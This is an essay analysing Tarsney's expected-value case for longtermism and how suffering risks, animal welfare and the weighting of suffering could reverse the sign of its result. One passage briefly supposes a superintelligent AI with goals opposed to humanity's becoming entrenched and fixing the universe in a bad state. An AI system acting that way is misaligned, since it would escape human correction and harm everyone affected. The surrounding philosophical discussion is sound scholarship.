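# Suffering risks and the sign of the future in Tarsney's case for longtermism

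## Tarsney's model of a civilization that settles space

Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on the possible effects of our actions on the far future. Its defenders argue from how large that future could be. Earth could stay habitable for about another 500 million years, and descendants who spread to other stars could use vastly more matter and energy than one planet holds. If so, a tiny improvement in humanity's odds of survival might matter more than almost anything we could do for people alive today.

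The epistemic challenge to longtermism is that our foresight may fade so quickly that most of the good we can expect to do lies in the near term, however large the future may be. Nobody seems able to predict the far future. Expert political forecasters often do little better than chance even a few years out, and it is hard to find anyone in history who foresaw the effects of their own actions centuries ahead. The philosopher G. E. Moore wrote in 1903 that nobody choosing rationally would rely on a forecast reaching past a few centuries. Christian Tarsney tried to quantify the challenge in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, a 2023 paper in *Synthese*.

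Tarsney's ethical assumptions favour longtermism. He assumes that rational agents give precise probabilities to the possibilities that bear on a decision, that the value of an outcome is the total welfare in it, and that agents should choose the option with the highest expected value, meaning the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. He then picks mostly pessimistic empirical figures to see whether longtermism still holds.

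None of this shows whether the future would be worth having. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of an outcome with severe suffering on a cosmic scale, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Such a future could also contain happiness, even more happiness than suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) gives the example of a future with 10^25 unhappy beings and 10^35 happy ones, and counts it as an s-risk. S-risks threaten Tarsney's model because it multiplies the value of one settled star by thousands, millions or billions of stars. If the expected value of a settled star were negative, the same multiplication would make saving civilization enormously harmful.

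### Two ways to spend $1 million

Tarsney imagines a philanthropist with $1 million and two options. Option N spends the money on public health in poor countries. The charity evaluator GiveWell put the cost of saving a life with vitamin A supplements at about $3,000, so $1 million saves about 333 lives. Tarsney values each life saved at 30 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is the value of a year in good health. He defines the total, 10,000 QALYs, as one valon (V). N is worth 1 V by definition, so the other option is better if it is worth more than 1 V.

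Option L spends the money on reducing existential risk, say through research on pandemics from novel pathogens. For simplicity, Tarsney assumes that it has no near-term benefits. It raises the probability that the world will be in a target state S a thousand years from now. The world is in S if the accessible universe, the region we could reach at or below the speed of light, contains an intelligent civilization.

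For a plan like this to succeed, S has to be better in expectation than its absence, and we have to be able to make S more likely. S also has to last once we have it, and its absence would have had to last too, or we would only have brought S about sooner. Tarsney thinks sceptics do best to question whether these states would last, so he builds his models to test that. He treats the value of S, which s-risks bear on, much more simply, though he returns at the end of the paper to the worry that a civilization might survive without staying good.

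Tarsney models the events that could end L's effect as exogenous nullifying events, or ENEs. A negative ENE, such as a war, a lethal pathogen or a cosmic catastrophe, destroys a civilization that survived the first thousand years. A positive ENE brings a civilization into a universe that lacked one, as when another intelligent species evolves on Earth after our extinction, or aliens arrive. After either kind of event, L makes no further difference. For example, having survived the twenty-second century brings no further benefit once a war kills everyone in the year 5000, and our extinction does no further harm once a new species builds its own civilization a million years later. "Exogenous" means only that these events come from outside the model and that choosing L or N does not change their probability.

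### The equation

Count time, t, in years from the boundary a thousand years ahead. The expected value of L is then

EV(L) = p × ∫ (v_e + v_s × n(t)) × e^(-rt) dt

where the integral runs over the whole far future, up to the point at which the universe can no longer support intelligent life. Tarsney puts that end at 10^14 years, roughly when the last stars burn out. The exact date hardly matters, because if L is still producing appreciable value after 100 million years it overtook N long before.

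The term in brackets is the difference in value a civilization makes in a given year. Part of it, v_e, is the extra value realized on Earth each year because a civilization exists. The rest comes from other stars, where v_s is the difference in expected value per settled star per year between a universe with a civilization and one without, and n(t) is the number of stars settled by time t. The factor e^(-rt) is the probability that no ENE has occurred by time t, where r is the expected number of ENEs per year. Multiplying the bracketed term by this factor and adding up the results over all years gives the value of entering the far future with a civilization rather than without one. L changes the probability of entering the far future with a civilization only slightly, by p.

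Value grows with the cube of time because the settled region is an expanding sphere. Tarsney supposes that settlers move outward in every direction at a constant average speed, so the sphere's radius grows in proportion to time and its volume grows with the cube of time. A larger volume contains more stars and resources, and he assumes that a mature civilization turns resources into population and welfare at a roughly constant rate. At a tenth of the speed of light, and with his figure for the density of stars in the Milky Way, settlers reach about 92,000 stars in 10,000 years and eight times as many in 20,000 years.

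Earth soon becomes a minor part of the total. On Tarsney's more modest figure for v_s, twenty settled stars match Earth's output, and the settlers have twenty stars after about 600 years. The expansion that makes L valuable in his equation also worries writers on s-risks. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, lists large-scale space colonization among the factors they think make such outcomes more likely or more severe.

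ENEs counteract the cubic growth in value. If r is 0.0001, one event occurs every 10,000 years on average. The chance that none has occurred is about 37 percent after 10,000 years and below one in 20,000 after 100,000 years. This decline has the same mathematical form as exponential discounting in economics, but it reflects the shrinking chance that our choice still affects later lives, not a judgment that those lives count for less. Exponential decline eventually overtakes cubic growth, so the result depends on how much value accumulates first.

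### The figures

To estimate p, Tarsney asks how much humanity could improve its chance of surviving the next thousand years if it devoted all its effort to that goal. He thinks one percentage point is a very safe lower bound. He then calculates the share of that effort $1 million could buy. Five billion people working 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, put in 10^16 hours over a thousand years, and $1 million buys about 20,000 of those hours, or two trillionths of the total. Multiplying that share by one percentage point gives p = 2×10^-14. He uses this figure even though he thinks it is almost certainly far too low, since early money should do more good than late money. He notes that another published estimate implies a p of 10^-7 or more.

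For v_e, Tarsney assumes that Earth keeps producing about as much value as it does today, 6 billion QALYs a year, or 6×10^5 V. Settlement begins at the thousand-year boundary and proceeds at a tenth of the speed of light (0.1c). He admits that this speed is less cautious than his other choices.

The value of a settled star is much harder to estimate, and Tarsney offers two scenarios. In "Space Opera", humans or creatures much like them live on Earth-like planets. Most stars are red dwarfs and many have no hospitable planet, so he assumes an average of 300 million people per star, each living a happy life worth one QALY a year. That comes to 3×10^4 V per star per year.

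In "Dyson Spheres", the settlers surround each star with structures that capture its energy to run simulated minds. The number of minds comes from *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), which divides an estimate of the computing power obtainable from one star, 10^42 operations per second, by about 10^17 for a human brain, giving 10^25 minds per star. Tarsney uses 10^20 V per star per year in his model, although 10^25 QALYs divided by 10,000 is 10^21 V. This factor of ten changes little because the scenarios differ by more than fifteen orders of magnitude, and his main results use the Space Opera figure anyway.

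Tarsney does not try to estimate the remaining parameter, r. He is fairly confident that it is below 0.01 a year, and he sees no clear reason to rule out values as small as 10^-20. So he calculates EV(L) for a wide range of values of r and lets readers choose among them.

### Results with and without settlement

If humanity settles space, L is worth more than N whenever r is below about 0.000135 per year, or one ENE every 7,400 years. Tarsney considers this rate to be on the high side of plausible long-run rates. The most pessimistic academic estimate he knows of for the present century is Martin Rees's, which gives humanity even odds of surviving it, equivalent to a rate of about 0.007 per year. If the rate stayed that high forever, L would be worth far less than N.

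He also considers a "steady state" model in which humanity never leaves the Solar System. This model has no term for other stars, and he ends it after 500 million years, when the brightening Sun may make Earth uninhabitable. The table gives his results for both models in valons, with N always worth 1.

| ENEs per year (r) | EV(L) with settlement | EV(L) in the steady state |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 1.23×10^-6 | 1.2×10^-6 |
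| 10^-3 | 3.44×10^-4 | 1.2×10^-5 |
| 10^-4 | 3.32 | 1.2×10^-4 |
| 10^-5 | 3.32×10^4 | 1.2×10^-3 |
| 10^-6 | 4.74×10^7 | 1.2×10^-2 |
| 10^-8 | 4.49×10^11 | 1.19 |

The settlement column jumps from 3.32 to 33,200 because of the cubic growth. The integral of t^3 × e^(-rt) over all future time is 6/r^4, so while the settlers are still filling the Milky Way, a tenfold fall in r makes L ten thousand times more valuable. The next tenfold fall multiplies L's value by only about 1,400, because much of that value then lies more than 1.3 million years in the future, when settlers moving at 0.1c have filled the galaxy and further stars are scarce.

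The fourth power also makes the threshold for r fairly insensitive to the choice of benchmark. In a 2019 talk, also titled *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney compared L with cash transfers to the very poor, which he valued at 3,000 QALYs per $1 million, and got a threshold of 0.000182. Replacing cash transfers with a benchmark more than three times as good lowered the threshold by only about a quarter.

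L does much worse in the steady state. Earth's output multiplied by p is 1.2×10^-8 V a year, which takes a very long time to add up to a single valon. L comes out ahead only if r is below about 0.000000012, or one event in more than 80 million years. Even with no ENEs, it never exceeds 6 V. Tarsney calls the threshold extremely demanding, since the chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth might exceed it on its own. More favorable assumptions raise the threshold: with p at 10^-10 and a Solar System supporting a hundred times today's value, L wins at any r below about 0.006. On his chosen figures, though, the argument depends on other stars, which supply all but about a thousandth of a valon of L's 33,200 at r = 10^-5.

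Apart from r, the most important number is v_s, the value of a settled star, and both of Tarsney's scenarios for it describe happy lives. The 300 million people of Space Opera live about as well as happy people do now, and the simulated minds of Dyson Spheres have happy or otherwise valuable experiences. Bostrom also explicitly assumed that the lives in question would be worthwhile. He thought this assumed little, because a civilization able to colonize the supercluster could probably provide at least minimally good conditions. Tarsney is cautious about the size of v_s, assuming few habitable planets and modest populations, but neither of his scenarios has a typical settled star containing more misery than happiness. He acknowledges in a footnote that v_s can be negative, but assumes that its expected value is not, even with the Dyson Spheres case set aside.

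## How the result depends on the sign of a settled star's value

Flipping only the sign of v_s in Tarsney's model changes the value of option L at r = 10^-5 from 33,200 V to about −33,200 V. The harm from each $1 million spent on preventing extinction would then equal the good from $33 billion of public health spending.

The objection from s-risks runs as follows:

1. If humanity settles space, EV(L) is almost proportional to v_s.
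2. v_s can be negative.
3. There is some chance that a surviving civilization will create suffering on an astronomical scale, and we can't take it for granted that good futures outweigh that chance.
4. So the expected value of v_s may be negative, in which case L does harm in expectation.

Tarsney accepts the first two premises. He calls EV(L) "nearly linear in v_s" when r is small. It is not exactly linear because Earth's output does not depend on v_s. He also notes that the welfare of nonhuman animals could raise or lower v_s, especially in Space Opera, where settlers might bring animals along, but he leaves animals out for simplicity.

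The third premise is hard to reject on Tarsney's own principles. A reviewer of his paper suggested that the probability of Dyson Spheres might be as low as 10^-1000. Tarsney replied that this was overconfident, because the scenario requires only technology that looks feasible and motives we can understand. But a civilization that could run 10^25 happy minds around a star could also run 10^25 miserable ones. That would require different motives, which may be much less likely, but it would be strange to give them a probability of 10^-1000. Doubts about whether simulated minds have experiences don't weaken the premise either, since they reduce the weight of happy and miserable minds alike.

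The argument's conclusion is only that L *may* do harm. To show that L *does* harm, we would need to weight the good and bad futures by their probabilities and compare them.

### How bad would a settled star have to be?

The table gives the values of v_s, in QALYs per star per year, at which Tarsney's verdict changes. He does not calculate these himself; we worked them out by putting other numbers into his equation. His Space Opera figure for v_s is 300 million.

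| ENEs per year (r) | L beats N if v_s is above | L is worse than doing nothing if v_s is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 900 billion | −11 million |
| 10^-4 | 90 million | −11,000 |
| 10^-5 | 9,000 | −11 |
| 10^-6 | 6 | −0.08 |

Between the two thresholds, L does some good, or at least no harm, but less good than N. At r = 10^-5 that range is tiny. If we spread 9,000 QALYs over the 300 million people around an average star, each gets about a quarter of an hour of healthy life per year, so L would still beat N even if life in space were barely worth living. If v_s is negative, Earth's output can make up for only 11 QALYs of net misery per star per year, or about one second per person. When v_s is anywhere near the size Tarsney assumes, L is far better than public health spending if v_s is positive and enormously harmful if it is negative.

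Tarsney concentrated on whether L's effects would last partly because he thought plausible pessimism about the value of survival could less easily shrink EV(L) by many orders of magnitude. He is right about shrinking, since at r = 10^-5, v_s would have to be about 33,000 times smaller before N won. In a 2020 draft, he guessed that counting other species, or letting welfare per person vary, would probably change his results by no more than one or two orders of magnitude, though he added that this was far from obvious. With an error of that size, N would still lose at r = 10^-5. But he also described the sign of the effects on nonhumans as very unclear, and an error in the sign could reverse the verdict even if the adjustment looked small in orders of magnitude.

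### A lower bound built from favourable cases

So far v_s has been a single number. Tarsney thinks relying on single numbers is a mistake when we are this uncertain. Ideally, he says, we would give each parameter a full probability distribution. But EV(L) would then depend heavily on the extreme ends of those distributions, and we have no data to estimate them.

Tarsney uses a minimum-confidence method instead. For each uncertain parameter, he picks a value favourable to longtermism and a probability so low that he thinks anyone who went lower would be overconfident. He assigns space settlement a probability of at least one in a thousand. Conditional on settlement, he assigns at least one in a thousand to r being 10^-6 or lower, one in a hundred to settlers travelling at 0.8c or faster, and one in a million to v_s being at least 10^20 V, the Dyson Spheres figure. He then works out how much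 L must be worth if these minimum probabilities hold.

In the Dyson Spheres calculation, Tarsney sets r at 10^-3, a rate at which L normally does far worse than N. With 10^20 V per star per year, L would still be worth about 1.1 trillion V. Multiplying this by a one-in-a-thousand probability of settlement and a one-in-a-million probability of Dyson Spheres leaves 1,110 V, more than a thousand times the value of N. Small probabilities of settlement alone, or of settlement at high speed, leave L worth almost nothing. A small probability of a low r gives 47 V, and all four minimum probabilities together give about 160 billion V.

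The 1,110 V figure is a lower bound only if v_s averages zero or more "conditional on its being less than the 'Dyson sphere' value", as Tarsney assumes in a footnote about negative values.

To see why, split EV(L) into three parts:

EV(L) = (contribution of settled futures with v_s of at least 10^20 V) + (contribution of all other settled futures) + (contribution of futures without settlement)

Each part's contribution is the probability of its futures multiplied by L's value in them. Tarsney's 1,110 V comes almost entirely from the first part, with a very small amount from the third. He leaves out the middle part, which contains nearly every settled future, from Space Opera to the worst s-risks. If the middle part is zero or positive, leaving it out cannot make the total too high. If it is negative, the true total could be below 1,110 V, possibly far below.

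Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry made this point in a 2022 critique of Tarsney's draft, written for the Red Team Challenge, a programme run by Training for Good. Tarsney assumed in his 2020 draft that v_s had no chance of being negative, but he had already relaxed this assumption in his April 2022 draft, before the critique. The published paper repeats the weaker version word for word, although the critics thank him for comments on their work.

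The weaker version allows for s-risks, but it is still hard to satisfy because it removes the best outcomes and keeps the worst. Suppose three equally likely futures are worth 100, 0 and −100. Their average is zero, but without the best one it is −50. Any distribution of v_s that is symmetric about zero and gives some probability to values above the cutoff fails in the same way. For instance, if v_s had one chance in a million of being 10^20 V, the same chance of being −10^20 V, and was zero otherwise, its average below the cutoff would be about −10^14 V.

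*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint, argues that we may be so ignorant of conditions thousands or millions of years ahead that we should treat the total value of the long-term future as symmetric around zero. If we hold the same view of v_s and give Dyson Spheres any probability, Tarsney's assumption is false.

If the assumption is false, L is no longer guaranteed to be worth at least 1,110 V, but it could still be worth that much or more. Whether L beats N depends on the average of v_s over all settled futures, including the best ones. One chance in a million of 10^20 V adds 10^14 V to that average, so on Tarsney's figures L would still beat N even if the remaining futures averaged almost −10^14 V per star per year. If the distribution is symmetric around zero, the average is zero and L loses to N. L still does no expected harm in that case, because it keeps the small value that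 comes from Earth.

Earth's output also makes the assumption slightly stricter than necessary. Friedman and colleagues point out in a note that L could have positive value in the middle group of futures even if v_s averaged slightly below zero there. At r = 10^-3, Earth's output could offset an average as low as −11 million QALYs per star, as the table shows, but this is very small compared with a possible −10^20 V.

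### Adding the worst futures

Friedman and colleagues describe negative versions of both of Tarsney's scenarios. In a negative Space Opera, worth −10^4 V per star per year, settlers might take factory farming with them, spread wild ecosystems in which suffering outweighs everything else, or live under totalitarian regimes that make human lives bad on average. Friedman and colleagues suspect that −10^4 V is too mild, since suffering seems easier to cause than happiness and animals usually outnumber people. In the negative Dyson Spheres scenario, worth −10^20 V, computers around each star run minds that suffer.

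They then ask how likely the second scenario must be to make Tarsney's assumption false. They compare it with a good Space Opera worth 10^4 V and write that the average below the cutoff turns negative once the terrible outcome is more than 10^-14 times as likely as the good one. Their figures imply a threshold of 10^-16, because 10^20 is 10^16 times as large as 10^4, so the assumption fails at a relative probability a hundred times lower than they say.

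Even so, Friedman and colleagues do not think this changes the conclusion of Tarsney's paper. They think the best futures probably outweigh the worst, and object mainly that he should have discussed the matter. Their position is reasonable, but it gives up much of what made his method attractive. He wanted a result that did not depend on guesses about the extreme ends of a distribution, and they defend his conclusion with such a guess.

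A simple extension of Tarsney's calculation shows how much the result depends on the guess. It keeps his one-in-a-million probability that v_s is 10^20 V and adds a probability q, also conditional on settlement, that v_s is −10^20 V. EV(L) is about 550 V when q is half the favourable probability, and 11 V when q is 99 percent of it. L has a higher expected value than N until q reaches about 99.9 percent of the favourable probability, and EV(L) becomes negative almost as soon as q exceeds the favourable probability. If q is twice the favourable probability, EV(L) is about −1,100 V.

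Nobody can estimate probabilities like these to within a factor of two. Someone who assigns a probability of one in a million to happy Dyson Spheres and two in a million to miserable ones reaches the opposite verdict to Tarsney's, and it is hard to see what evidence would prove them wrong. Tarsney writes that accounting for uncertainty tends to strengthen the case for longtermism because the potential upside is so enormous. That is true if the uncertainty is mostly about how good the future will be, but if it also covers how bad the future could be, more uncertainty can raise or lower EV(L) by a large amount.

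### Bad futures that last longer

A bad future could outweigh a good one just by lasting longer, even without Dyson Spheres. Suppose we are 99 percent confident in Space Opera, with one ENE every 100,000 years on average, and give the remaining 1 percent to a future exactly as bad as Space Opera is good, but with one ENE every million years. Tarsney's results for those two rates are 33,200 V and 47.4 million V. The good future therefore contributes about 33,000 V and the bad one about −474,000 V, so L does far more expected harm than good. The bad future would cancel the good one at a probability of only about 0.07 percent, or one in 1,400.

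The bad future counts for so much because a civilization that lasts ten times as long also settles more stars. Faster settlement would similarly make a bad future worse.

For his combined lower bounds, Tarsney assumes either that r, v_s and the speed of settlement are independent, or that values favourable to longtermism tend to go together. He thinks some correlation of that kind is natural and would raise EV(L) further. But a low r is favourable only if v_s is positive, so if the most stable civilizations tend to be bad ones, stability makes L worse.

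A good future and a bad one could each last a long time. Friedman and colleagues suggest that a superintelligent AI with goals opposed to ours would be very hard to dislodge, which could fix the universe in a bad state. They also suggest that a civilization with a superintelligent AI on its side would face fewer extinction events. They don't estimate which would last longer, and there is little evidence on the question.

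Uncertainty about r, the rate of ENEs, makes the question more pressing. Tarsney notes that the longer a civilization goes without an ENE, the more reason we have to think that the rate is low. The lowest rates we consider possible therefore come to dominate the later part of the calculation. So the sign of EV(L) could depend mostly on what the longest-lasting civilizations are like, even if they are rare. If those civilizations are bad, EV(L) could be negative even if most futures would be good.

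### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Many people would object that no sensible decision should depend on one-in-a-million chances of Dyson Spheres, whether the lives in them are happy or miserable. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs decide what to do. Tarsney shares the worry, and he thinks L's advantage over N could well depend on a combination of events with a joint probability of 10^-18 or less.

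Friedman and colleagues argue that if Tarsney counts the small chance of Dyson Spheres, he must also count less likely possibilities with larger stakes. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger claims magical powers and promises an absurdly large reward in return for your money. If you simply maximize expected value, a large enough promise should persuade you to pay, however little you believe it. So should a large enough threat. The critics say such reasoning could recommend trying to prevent births so that fewer people end up in various hells. They conclude that Tarsney's model implicitly assumes a limit on fanaticism that allows Dyson Spheres but excludes the mugger's promise.

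Tarsney has elsewhere defended a less fanatical rule based on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. The rule lets us depart from expected value when tiny probabilities would otherwise determine the choice, but less often when we are very uncertain about how much value the rest of the world contains. Tarsney tentatively concludes that even someone who rejects fanaticism must probably put existential risk first "when it maximizes expected value". Whether that condition holds depends on the sign of v_s, and if survival has negative expected value, the rule offers no support for L.

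In his 2023 paper he also proposes a simple test of how much a choice depends on extreme outcomes. We list an option's possible outcomes from worst to best, cut the same small probability off both ends, and recalculate. If a small cut changes which option is best, the choice depended on tiny probabilities. On his minimum figures, the chance that L prevents an extinction and that Dyson Spheres follow is about 2×10^-23. A cut of that size removes happy Dyson Spheres, and also removes miserable ones if they are no more likely. If they are more likely, some of their probability remains and we have to make a larger cut to remove it. Either way, we can't dismiss s-risks as too improbable while still counting happy Dyson Spheres of the same probability.

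On Tarsney's figures, L has only a 2×10^-14 chance of making any difference. A rule that disregards chances that small disregards L altogether, so under that rule N is better whatever the future is like. L would look less fanatical if p were larger. If p were 10^-7, as another estimate he cites implies, L would be five million times as likely to matter. But p multiplies harm as well as benefit, so every negative figure above would also be five million times as large.

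A moderate cut leaves the less extreme settled futures, in which people live on planets, perhaps with farms and wild animals. At r = 10^-5, L beats public health spending if an average star in those futures produces more than about 9,000 QALYs a year, counting everyone who can suffer, and it does harm if the average is below −11.

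## Whether a settled future would be good or bad on balance

Whether the average settled star is good or bad on balance depends on who lives there and what their lives are like. Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, breaks the future's value at each date into three factors: the probability that civilization survives until then, the number of morally relevant beings alive, and the average value of their lives. Tarsney's v_s roughly combines the last two for one star. Only the average value of a life can be negative, and Sittler gives the example of life under a permanently stable, repressive world government.

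For simplicity, Sittler assumes that population and quality of life vary independently across possible worlds. If they don't, the expected value of the future can be negative even when the average quality of life is positive. Suppose a star has even odds of supporting either 1 million people whose lives are worth +1 each, or 100 million beings whose lives are worth −0.5 each. Average quality across the two cases is +0.25 and average population is 50.5 million, which multiply to about +12.6 million. But the true expected value is −24.5 million, because the bad future has a hundred times as many beings. Bad futures might well have larger populations than good ones. Farmed animals outnumber farmers, and a small simulated mind would presumably need less computation than a human-sized one.

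### Good on purpose, bad by accident

The best-known argument for optimism comes from the philosopher William MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. MacAskill argues that people often create good things because they are good, for themselves or for others, but rarely create suffering for its own sake. Even torturers usually want something else, such as a confession or obedience. So as people gain more control over the world, we should expect more of what they want and less of what nobody wants. MacAskill finds it much easier to see why people would build the best possible future than the worst.

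Happy and miserable Dyson Spheres would both be deliberate projects, so if MacAskill is right about motives, these extreme cases are a reason to expect the future to be good on balance.

But most minds might exist for some other purpose. Suppose some stars power happy minds that exist for their own sake, and others power slightly miserable minds that do useful work. Say a star of workers is one hundredth as bad as a star of happy minds is good. The workers' misery would then outweigh the others' happiness if worker stars were more than a hundred times as common. That ratio doesn't seem far-fetched, since people today breed far more animals for food than for the animals' own enjoyment.

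People can also cause suffering deliberately without valuing it, as when they punish, take revenge or make threats. A civilization that could simulate minds could threaten to torture copies of people its rival cares about. The usual reply is that a successful threat never has to be carried out, and that a rival known never to give in isn't worth threatening. Both points make such suffering less likely, but others soon stop believing someone who never acts on threats. Nobody knows how often civilizations would make such threats or carry them out.

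### Indifference, competition and war

Factory farming is the clearest present case of suffering as a by-product. Buyers want cheap meat, and hardly any of them want chickens to suffer. Whatever beings do the work in a settled galaxy could suffer in the same way.

Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz address this possibility in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), the most detailed defence of the optimistic view. They argue that if future agents are mostly indifferent to the welfare of their "tools", the agents will affect these powerless beings only through side effects that are random in expectation. The expected welfare of such beings then depends on how well they fare by default.

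A commenter in the forum thread *What are your thoughts on A longtermist critique of "The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive"?* replied that the effects of our indifference to chickens have not looked random. They include severe confinement, the spread of disease, breeding that causes chronic pain, and birds boiled alive. The reply is convincing for animals because farmers select for fast growth and low cost. When an animal's comfort costs money, competition lowers its welfare even though nobody intends it.

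Simulated workers might differ from farmed chickens because their designers could leave out the capacity for pain. Chickens evolved that capacity, and farmers have to work with animals that have it. The designer of a mind would have no reason to include pain unless it made the mind more useful. In animals, pain signals damage and teaches them what to avoid. Designers who are indifferent to suffering will build minds that suffer if those minds learn faster or with fewer resources, and will leave suffering out if it serves no purpose or uses extra computing power. So the welfare of an enormous number of future minds may depend on whether suffering makes a mind more useful, an engineering question that nobody can answer yet.

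War is another possible source of harm. Radio signals would take years to travel between settlements around different stars, so a central government could not easily keep the peace. Each settlement might arm itself for fear of its neighbours and have less to spend on its inhabitants. Distance would also protect them, though, because an attack across several light years would be slow and expensive. A war that destroyed civilization altogether would also end the harm. Long rivalries would lower v_s more, because they could keep populations large and miserable for millions of years.

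Optimists can reply that technology will separate production from suffering. A civilization able to reach other stars could probably make meat without animals. But people today could also stop buying factory-farmed meat, and most don't, so technology helps most when the humane option is also cheaper.

### Whether later generations would correct mistakes

Our descendants may know more than we do and care about more kinds of beings. If so, they could correct whatever mistakes early settlers made. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give a lot of weight to future people's values, and judge the future by the moral preferences we would have after ideal reflection.

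Tarsney uses a different standard, total welfare, and the two can conflict. Thoughtful people might value wilderness and fill other planets with forests and oceans, even if most of the animals there died young and in pain. Such a future could satisfy everyone's considered preferences and still contain more suffering than happiness. Inferring a positive v_s from good reflection therefore also requires assuming that reflection leads people to care about the welfare of every being that has any.

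A related argument is that survival preserves the option to stop settlement if it turns out to be harmful, whereas extinction is irreversible. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, a section of a master's thesis in philosophy, rejects this argument and credits Brauner and Grosse-Holz with earlier versions of the objection. An option is worth having only if whoever holds it will use it well, and a civilization that would notice astronomical suffering, care about it and agree to end it is unlikely to have caused it.

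A made-up example shows how much correction might be needed. Suppose survival has an 80 percent chance of leading to a future worth +1 and a 20 percent chance of leading to one worth −5. The expected value is −0.2. It would rise to −0.1 if one in ten of the bad civilizations stopped before doing any harm, and would reach zero only if one in five did. They would also have to stop everywhere. An order from Earth would overtake settlers moving at a tenth of the speed of light, but nobody on Earth could make them obey it.

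MacAskill himself has become more cautious about relying on moral progress. In 2025 the research organization Forethought published his essay series *Better Futures*, parts of which were co-written. The series rejects the view, discussed in *No Easy Eutopia*, that society would reach a near-best future in a wide range of scenarios without aiming for one. *Convergence and Compromise* argues against expecting most people to come to recognize what is good and be moved to pursue it, even in reasonably good conditions where no early event locks later generations into a poor outcome. It rejects two arguments for expecting such convergence, one based on present moral agreement and the other on past progress.

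However, a future can fall far short of the best and still be better than nothing. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* reports the claim that raising the value of a surviving future from 10 percent to 12.5 percent would do as much good as eliminating the risk of not surviving. The arithmetic works if our chance of survival is 80 percent, since either change then adds two percentage points. But the comparison assumes that a surviving future is worth more than zero. The essays give us less reason to count on moral progress, but someone could accept all of them and still expect a good future.

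The historical record is hard to use for similar reasons. Human living standards have risen enormously over the past two centuries, but people also invented factory farming in that period. The rise in living standards also adds little to MacAskill's argument from intentions, because it happened largely through people pursuing what they wanted. Treating the rise and the argument as independent evidence would count much of the same evidence twice.

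### Animals

Total welfarism counts all welfare, so it gives no reason to leave animals out. In *Animals and Longtermism*, Horta and Rozas (2024) argue that longtermists should care what the future may be like for all sentient beings, and that it is a mistake to define longtermism in terms of humans and their descendants.

Tarsney leaves animals out for simplicity, but this involves a substantial assumption. He says in a footnote to the published paper that his figure for Earth implicitly assumes the total welfare of animals here is roughly the same whether or not a civilization exists. But people can change that total by clearing forests, emptying oceans and building farms. Clearing habitats may reduce suffering if most wild animals have bad lives, but it destroys something valuable if most have good lives. Farming can lower the total in either case. On other planets, settlers would probably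 find no wildlife to displace, so any animals they brought would count in full towards v_s.

In a preprint, Browning and Veit (2022) quote Tarsney's guess that including other species would change his results by at most one or two orders of magnitude, as an example of how longtermists notice animals and then set them aside. Orders of magnitude are the wrong measure here because they describe how many times larger or smaller a total becomes, while the value of animals' lives is added to the total.

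In Tarsney's Space Opera scenario, the 300 million people around an average star produce 300 million QALYs a year. If settlers kept 15 animals per person, and each animal's life were bad enough to subtract a tenth of a QALY a year, the animals would subtract 450 million QALYs, leaving a total of −150 million. This total is half the size of the original figure, well within one order of magnitude, but it is negative, so L would fall from 33,200 V to about −16,600 V at one nullifying event every 100,000 years.

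Whether a tenth of a QALY is reasonable depends on how we compare welfare between species. In the published version of their chapter, *Longtermism and Animals*, Browning and Veit call such comparisons an urgent research priority, but they don't insist on equal consideration. We can accept that a fish has weaker interests than a person, or feels less pleasure and pain, and give it less weight. But we need some weights before we can tell when animals or humans will dominate the calculation. If each animal subtracted only a thousandth of a QALY, it would take more than a thousand animals per person to make the total negative. A planet with farms might not hold that many, but one with oceans full of small fish easily could.

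Settlers might also bring no animals. Livestock need land, water and feed, which would be scarce in a new settlement, and plants or cultured meat could be cheaper. The case for a negative sign is stronger if people recreate Earth's ecosystems, because wild populations can grow without anyone paying to feed them. Even then, we would need to know whether the average wild animal has a bad life. Many species produce huge numbers of young that die soon after hatching. This suggests that the average life is bad, but only if those young can suffer and their short lives contain little good.

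Counting animals could also make the alternative to L look better. Tarsney notes that improving conditions for farmed animals or promoting veganism is arguably more cost-effective than any near-term programme that mainly benefits humans. He chose public health as his benchmark partly to avoid such uncertain comparisons. But when nullifying events are rare, L beats this benchmark by enough that it would also beat a much better one, so counting animals threatens his conclusion mainly because it could make v_s negative.

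### Giving suffering more weight

So far we have counted a unit of suffering as exactly as bad as a unit of happiness is good. Many people concerned about s-risks think suffering matters more. Suppose all experience in a future is equally intense, a fraction f of it is suffering, and each unit of suffering counts k times as much as a unit of happiness. Happiness then contributes 1 − f and suffering subtracts kf, so the total is

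1 − f − kf = 1 − f(1 + k)

and the future is bad on balance once f exceeds 1/(1 + k).

| Weight of suffering (k) | Share of suffering that makes the total negative |
|---|---|
| 1 | more than 50% |
| 3 | more than 25% |
| 9 | more than 10% |
| 99 | more than 1% |

Suppose 300 million people live around a star and a fifth of all their experience is suffering. If a person-year of happiness counts as one QALY and suffering has equal weight, the star produces 180 million QALYs a year. If suffering counts five times as much, it produces −60 million. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about this star and still disagree about whether it should exist, because they weigh suffering differently.

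Some philosophers go further and hold that no amount of happiness can make up for the most extreme suffering. On that view, even a small amount of extreme suffering could make an otherwise wonderful galaxy worse than an empty one. One argument for the view is that it avoids what Gustaf Arrhenius called the very repugnant conclusion. If we simply add up welfare, a world of people in torment, together with enough people whose lives are barely worth living, can be better than a world where everyone is extremely happy. Counting suffering ten times as much doesn't avoid this conclusion, because we can add ten times as many of the barely good lives.

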